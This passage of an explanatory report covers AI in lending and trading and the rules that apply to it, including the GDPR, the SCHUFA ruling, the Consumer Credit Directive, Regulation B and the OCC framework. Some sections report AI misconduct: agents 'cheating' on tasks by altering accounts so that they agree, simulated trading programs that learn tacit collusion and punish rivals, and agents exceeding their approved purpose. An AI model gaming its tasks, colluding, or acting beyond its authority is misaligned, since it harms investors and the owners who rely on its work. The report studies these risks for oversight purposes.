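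The result shows what could happen but doesn't measure how common it is. In the British survey, the three largest suppliers of AI models accounted for 54 per cent of reported relationships with model suppliers. But two banks that buy the same language model may use it only to read documents, and still score applicants with models fitted to their own customers. The concern applies more directly to companies like Upstart, which supply the credit model itself to many lenders. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that house prices moved more closely together where lenders shared underwriting systems, which is some of the best field evidence that shared methods can affect a whole market.

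### AI traders in simulated markets

A similar problem could arise in trading. If ten funds each sell $100 million of a bond on different days, buyers have to absorb $100 million a day. If the funds use similar models and all sell in response to the same news one morning, buyers have to absorb $1 billion at once and the price may collapse. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that agents responding to similar information could amplify volatility and shortages of cash, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank has been running its own simulations, which focus on such herding, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports.

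Published simulations have produced conflicting results on whether AI traders would behave like this. In their 2025 paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the US Federal Reserve tested language models in a classic laboratory experiment. Each trader has some private information about an asset and can see what earlier traders did. The models relied mainly on their private information and followed the crowd less than people had. However, instructions to maximise profit could lead them to herd when following others was the best strategy.

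This test is about copying other traders, but the ten funds in the example sell together without copying each other, because they reason in the same way from the same news. A language model that doesn't copy other traders could still cause that kind of sale.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found a different danger in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Their simulated traders learned by trial and error, repeating what had made money. The programs learned to trade less aggressively against one another without communicating or being told to cooperate. They made higher profits than competition would normally allow, and prices became less informative. In some conditions, the programs had learned to punish a rival that traded too aggressively. In others, they had learned to avoid aggressive trading after unlucky losses, and all made the same mistake because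 they learned in the same way. In both cases, other investors would lose money, although no programmer had intended it.

Both simulations use much simpler markets than real ones, and firms have not yet handed the simulated decisions over to AI. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. The simulations are better evidence of what regulators should look for than of what markets will do.

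### Language models as mortgage underwriters

Bowen, Price and colleagues tested language models on loan decisions in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024). They took real US mortgage applications, varied the applicant's stated race and credit score, and asked each model whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. Because the applications were otherwise identical, any difference in decisions between black and white applicants came from the model.

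The models recommended refusing black applicants more often and charging them higher interest rates, especially those with low credit scores. With one leading model, a black applicant needed a score about 120 points higher than a white applicant's for the same chance of approval. Adding an instruction to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates.

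A bank today would use a much newer model and would not tell it the applicant's race, so the size of the gap probably doesn't carry over. But an agent that reads payslips and bank statements also sees names and addresses, which can indicate race. It is encouraging that a single added sentence helped, but a bank could lose that benefit as easily as it gained it, for example when somebody shortens the instructions. The method carries over better than the results, because a bank can send pairs of matched files through its whole chain of systems and compare the decisions without understanding any of the models.

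### Agents that cheat on assigned tasks

An accurate agent can still do a task in a way its owner would reject. For example, an agent told to make two sets of accounts agree might change one of them. In November 2026, Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Financial Policy Committee, compared this to an old problem in finance, that people who act for others don't always do what those others want.

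If a safety test found that one agent cheats in 1 per cent of its runs and another in 20 per cent, a bank would have good reason to prefer the first. Even that agent would be a concern in a long process. If it cheated independently in 1 per cent of runs at each of six steps, about 5.9 per cent of cases would involve cheating in at least one step, the same share as in the earlier example of ordinary errors.

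That calculation shows how small rates add up, but it isn't a forecast for a bank. Safety tests are not a random sample of office work, and an agent that reads payslips all day may have few opportunities to cheat. A bank can also restrict what an agent can change, so that an attempt to cheat fails. But a bank runs its agents far more often than a tester does, and with 100,000 cases a month it would meet situations that the tests leave out.

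The best test for a bank is therefore one run on its own process, with its own instructions, permissions and difficult files. Some of those files would contain planted errors, to see whether any later step catches them. The bank would have to repeat the test whenever a supplier changed the model.

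## What laws, court rulings and supervisors require

Few current rules require a bank to run a test like that. Most are meant to help customers after a decision, by giving them either an explanation or a way to take their case to a person. European law provides both, while US law relies mainly on explanations.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

In the EU, the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A firm can automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies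 on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing of personal data, whether by a fixed rule like the 36 per cent cap or by a neural network. The word "solely" seemed to let firms avoid the article, because a credit agency could say that the lender made the decision, and the lender could say that an employee did.

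In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had turned down an applicant after SCHUFA supplied negative information. When the applicant asked about the data behind the score, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

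The judges were worried about a gap in protection that could leave the applicant without a proper explanation from either the lender or the agency. The lender made the decision but could not explain the score, and the agency, which knew how it had calculated the score, would not have counted as the decision-maker. The court closed this gap, a version of the responsibility gap that philosophers describe, by making the agency answer for its score.

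The ruling also makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding an employee who nearly always follows the score, but the court did not say how much influence the score must have for the article to apply. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 people with a low score clearly draws strongly on it. It is less clear whether the same is true of a bank that refuses 60 of them after looking at their savings and income.

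### What an explanation has to contain

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this means in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she was not creditworthy enough according to the agency's automated assessment.

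The court ruled that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

That is a counterfactual explanation, which has a practical advantage over a list of scores for each fact because a lender can check it by changing one value and running the model again. If the electrician's application passes when the lender replaces her three bad months with ordinary ones, the statement "you would have passed with a full year's income" is true of that model. But this test doesn't show that those months should count against her.

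The requirement to explain what the agency actually did means that a firm using a post-hoc method has to show that the explanation accurately describes its model and is easy to read.

Like SCHUFA, Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The court ruled that a firm with a genuine secret must show the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer can see. An expert can therefore inspect the method even if the customer can't. This could help when a firm deliberately hides its method, but an official would still have to make sense of a model with 500 variables.

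### A right to reach a person

A newer EU law, the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, gives borrowers stronger rights from 20 November 2026. These rights apply whenever a lender's assessment of whether somebody can repay "involves" automated processing of personal data, so they apply even if an employee makes the final decision.

The borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. They can also give the lender their point of view and ask it to review both the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses the application, it must tell the borrower about these rights.

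In effect, the directive restores two of the loan officer's tasks, hearing facts that aren't in the file and taking responsibility for the result, but only for people who ask for a review. It doesn't specify how much time or information the reviewer must have. It also excludes mortgages and most loans above €100,000. If the electrician lived in the EU, the directive would cover a €20,000 loan for a new kitchen but not her mortgage application.

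The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further by regulating systems before anyone complains. It classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers of such systems must test them, use suitable data, keep records and design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret and override the output, and the Act specifically mentions that they should be aware of automation bias.

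These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, largely because the technical standards that firms would use to comply were not ready. The rights to an explanation and a review remain in place, but the delay puts off the duties most likely to prevent mistakes.

The Act also probably does not cover some of the worst cases, because its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A program that divided a year's income by 26, as Robodebt did, would probably not count as AI under the Act, although the GDPR would still apply to it.

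### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, when people still made most of these decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It isn't enough to say the applicant's score was too low. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered.

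The official commentary on Regulation B accepts two ways of choosing reasons from a scorecard. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose the electrician gets 90 points on an invented scorecard and needs 140.

| Factor | Electrician's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
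|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 20 | 45 | 50 |
| Existing debts | 30 | 50 | 75 |
| Repayment record | 40 | 45 | 60 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant lost 25 points on income, 20 on debts and 5 on her record, so the main reason is unsteady income. Compared with all applicants, she lost 30 points on income, 45 on debts and 20 on her record, so the main reason is her debts. Both answers are accurate and acceptable, but they would lead her to try different things before applying again. Explanations of a complex model also depend on the choice of baseline.

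The repayment record is not first on either list, so the electrician might not realise that someone else's phone bill had lowered her score. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers this problem better. A lender that refuses her because of a credit report must tell her which agency supplied it, and she can then get a free copy and dispute the bill.

Regulation B does not give applicants the right to have a person reconsider a credit decision. US law therefore depends more than EU law on the quality of the reasons lenders give.

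The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the credit rules for many lenders, issued two circulars about complex models. In 2022, it warned lenders not to use an algorithm that prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023, it added that a lender could not just tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form if that was not the real one. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents.

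The withdrawal did not change the Act or the duty to give reasons, as Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, points out in its *Response to the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' Request for Information* (2026). It argues that lenders should not use a model for refusals if the model can't produce specific and accurate reasons. It also cites a CFPB report from early 2025 as finding that banks could not explain some refusals by their AI scoring models as the law requires. Examiners don't choose banks at random, so this doesn't show how common the problem is.

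### Discrimination that nobody intended

Regulation B also used to let regulators and borrowers challenge disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral lending policy harms one protected group much more than others. The lender could be liable if it lacked a good enough business reason for the policy, or if another method would have served the same purpose with less unequal results. Nobody had to prove that the lender meant to discriminate, so this was the closest US credit law came to banning unintended harm.

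Since July 2026, Regulation B has not recognised liability for disparate impact. The CFPB argued that the text of the Act forbids unequal treatment and doesn't mention unequal effects. Better Markets replies that a model can discriminate through apparently neutral facts such as a postcode or a college, and that comparing results is often the only way to find out. It wants Congress to write disparate impact into the Act. The change does not affect a 2015 Supreme Court ruling that accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages.

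A Massachusetts case shows what the old approach could detect. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million. According to the state's attorney general, Earnest's underwriting model used the average loan default rate at each applicant's college. Suppose two graduates have the same income and credit score, but the default rate is 3 per cent at the first graduate's college and 11 per cent at the second's. The model would rate the second graduate as riskier. Better Markets reports that using these rates penalised graduates of historically Black colleges, including some with strong credit scores.

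The attorney general also objected to a fixed rule that automatically turned down some applicants because of their immigration status, and alleged that Earnest had trained models on its underwriters' arbitrary decisions and failed to test them for unequal results. The allegations therefore covered a complex model, a simple rule and poor human judgement built into software. Because Earnest settled, no court tested the allegations. The state relied partly on its own consumer-protection law, so similar cases remain possible there despite the federal change.

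Testing can also find a disparity without determining what the lender should do about it. The law firm Relman Colfax, acting as an independent monitor of Upstart's lending model, found differences in approval rates for Black applicants that it called "statistically and practically significant". The monitor could recommend an alternative model but could not require Upstart to use it, and Better Markets reports that Upstart declined to adopt an available model that would have reduced the differences.

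### Two American guides for bank supervisors

US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models in April 2026. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, advises banks to validate a model, normally before its first use, to compare its predictions with what happens, and to have independent experts challenge it. When a model's theory is hard to evaluate, a bank can instead measure the model's interpretability or compare it with other models.

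The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes simple arithmetic, and fixed rules and software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It therefore covers a traditional credit scorecard, but may not cover a coded debt limit taken from an old checklist. Knight Capital's order router, Robodebt's averaging and Horizon's accounts would probably also fall outside the definition. None of these belonged to a US bank, but a bank could have a similar system that the guidance doesn't cover.

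The guidance still expects a bank's general risk management to cover the excluded systems, and other rules may apply, like the one the SEC used against Knight. But the regulators have kept their most detailed advice for complex quantitative models.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, also withdrew the agency's 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models. It announced plans for a request for information on banks' use of AI, including AI agents.

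On 4 November 2026, the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework for examiners that concentrates on generative AI and agents.

| | April 2026 guidance | November 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Issued by | Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC | OCC |
| Written for | Banks, mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets | OCC examiners |
| Generative AI and agents | Excluded | Main subject |
| Fixed rules | Excluded unless a statistical, economic or financial theory lies behind them | Relevant when a rules-based agent can act, for example by starting a payment |
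| People's role | Independent experts challenge the model | Reviewers must be able to change what the system does |
| New legal duties | None | None |

The framework sorts AI by what could go wrong. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) quotes the framework's example of "a simple rules-based agent authorized to initiate transactions", which could pose a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with drafting. In the OCC's examples, AI that makes credit decisions in real time is in the highest of four risk tiers, and AI that assists underwriters is in the second. An assistant that summarises documents for credit memos is in the third if a person must approve its output.

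This last example may be too generous. If an agent's summary leaves out the electrician's savings, the underwriter could refuse her without knowing about them. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors that examiners may use to assign a system to a tier, including how reversible its actions are and how well anyone can explain its output. An examiner who applied these factors to the whole loan process might place the summary tool in a higher tier.

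The OCC is unusually direct about weak human review, warning against reducing a person's role to "a nominal click" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework*, 2026). According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, reviewers need the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or change the system's actions, or to stop the system. This list is close to what the experiments on reviewers suggest, but it leaves out feedback on whether reviewers' past decisions were right.

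Crowell & Moring add that banks may have to back up their claims about oversight with records of approvals and interventions. Such records could reveal the problem Citigroup's auditors found in 2020, when nobody was monitoring how often traders overrode warnings. If a reviewer approves 4,000 memos in a month and changes none, the bank should find out why. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because the memos may have been right.

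Under the framework, if an agent goes beyond its approved purpose, examiners may treat this as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. This makes sense for systems that act thousands of times a day, because an agent that exceeds its authority without causing harm may cause harm the next time.

### How much force the framework has

Examiners cannot penalise a bank just for departing from the OCC's framework. It creates no new duties, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Examiners can still raise concerns, but Crowell & Moring point out that a new rule limiting formal findings took effect on 2 November, two days before the OCC published the framework. OCC and FDIC examiners can now issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal instruction to fix a problem, only if the bank has broken a banking or related law or has an imprudent practice that meets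 the rule's test for material financial risk.

These requirements don't cover some of the harm that automated lending can cause. Suppose a bank's model refuses 200 creditworthy self-employed applicants a year because of a meaningless office code. The bank loses a little profit, and it may have broken no law if it gives accurate reasons and the applicants don't belong to a protected group. An examiner who noticed the problem could mention it, but might have no grounds for a formal finding.

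Better Markets criticised both documents. It argued in August that the April guidance covered familiar statistical models but exempted the newest and least understood systems. It also pointed out that the regulators had excluded AI for being new, fast-changing and complex, which the 2011 guidance had treated as signs of greater risk. An agent may answer the same question differently each time, so the regulators could reasonably reply that it needs different advice from models with stable outputs. But that doesn't justify leaving banks without any for more than six months.

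Better Markets was not satisfied with the November framework either. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's complaint that the framework ignores the risk of a model rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group also says that the OCC failed to make boards and senior managers ultimately responsible for AI.

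The complaint about reasons is partly overstated. One factor in the framework is whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale that satisfies legal duties, such as the duty to explain a refusal. But this factor affects only how risky the use appears, and does not bar a bank from using a model that scores badly. The group has a stronger case when it says that the framework leaves banks to decide for themselves what AI means for fair lending.

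### Doubts about relying on a reviewer

The EU is extending the right to human intervention, but some financial regulators have become less confident in it. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, considered keeping overall accountability more important. Under that approach, a senior manager answers for the whole system, whether or not somebody approves each decision.

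A reviewer might save one applicant from a mistake, but a manager who is held accountable has a reason to fix the system that keeps making it, and can't blame a junior employee who had six minutes per file. Accountability works only if someone outside the bank can detect the failure, which is hard when applicants don't know they were wrongly refused.

British rules already make senior managers in financial firms personally responsible for their areas. The FCA said in October 2026 that this responsibility includes AI systems, and that it wasn't yet asking for new powers. Legal 500 reports that the FCA also plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses. Regulators would learn from near-miss reports about some of the errors that a hard block or an alert employee stopped in time.

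British firms seem content with this approach. At roundtables the Bank of England held in late 2025, most participants saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI, although regulated firms are not neutral judges of how much regulation they need.

### Whether the rules reduce harm

No study seems to have measured how many wrongful refusals, unaffordable loans or false debts any of these rules has prevented. The EU's new credit rights have applied for only a few weeks, and the OCC's framework is just as recent. The US duty to give reasons is about 50 years old, but the available evidence on it mostly covers whether lenders comply rather than whether applicants are better off.

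A simple calculation shows why a right to review might help fewer people than it seems to promise. If a lender wrongly refuses N applicants, a share a of them ask for a review, and reviewers correct a share c of those cases, then

cases corrected = N × a × c.

Suppose N is 1,000, 10 per cent ask for a review, and reviewers correct half of the cases they see. The right then helps 50 people. Perfect reviewers would raise this to 100. If 40 per cent asked, the same share as responded in the Robodebt trials, reviewers who still missed half the mistakes would help 200 people, and the other 800 would get nothing. Getting people to ask can therefore help more people than training the reviewers.

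The benefit is much larger if the lender learns from the cases it corrects. A single complaint that exposed the office code could lead to a fix for everyone the code affects. But this doesn't happen automatically. In Robodebt, successful appeals did not stop the averaging. The OCC's framework offers a better approach, in which a bank may respond to an AI failure by identifying everyone affected, working out how much each person lost, and having somebody independent check that it has compensated them. National Law Review notes that this depends on records good enough to reconstruct what the system did.

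Settlements are equally weak evidence of reduced harm. Earnest's $2.5 million settlement shows that a state could identify a suspicious variable and make a lender pay. To find out whether borrowers benefited, researchers would need to compare Earnest's approvals, prices and defaults before and after the settlement with those of similar lenders.

The new EU directive offers a better opportunity to study the effect of human review, because most unsecured loans above €100,000 fall outside it. Researchers could compare refusals just below that limit with refusals just above it, before and after the directive begins to apply in November 2026. They would also need to know whether people who got a loan after a review repaid it, because a rise in approvals could mean either that reviewers were correcting mistakes or that they were approving loans borrowers could not afford.
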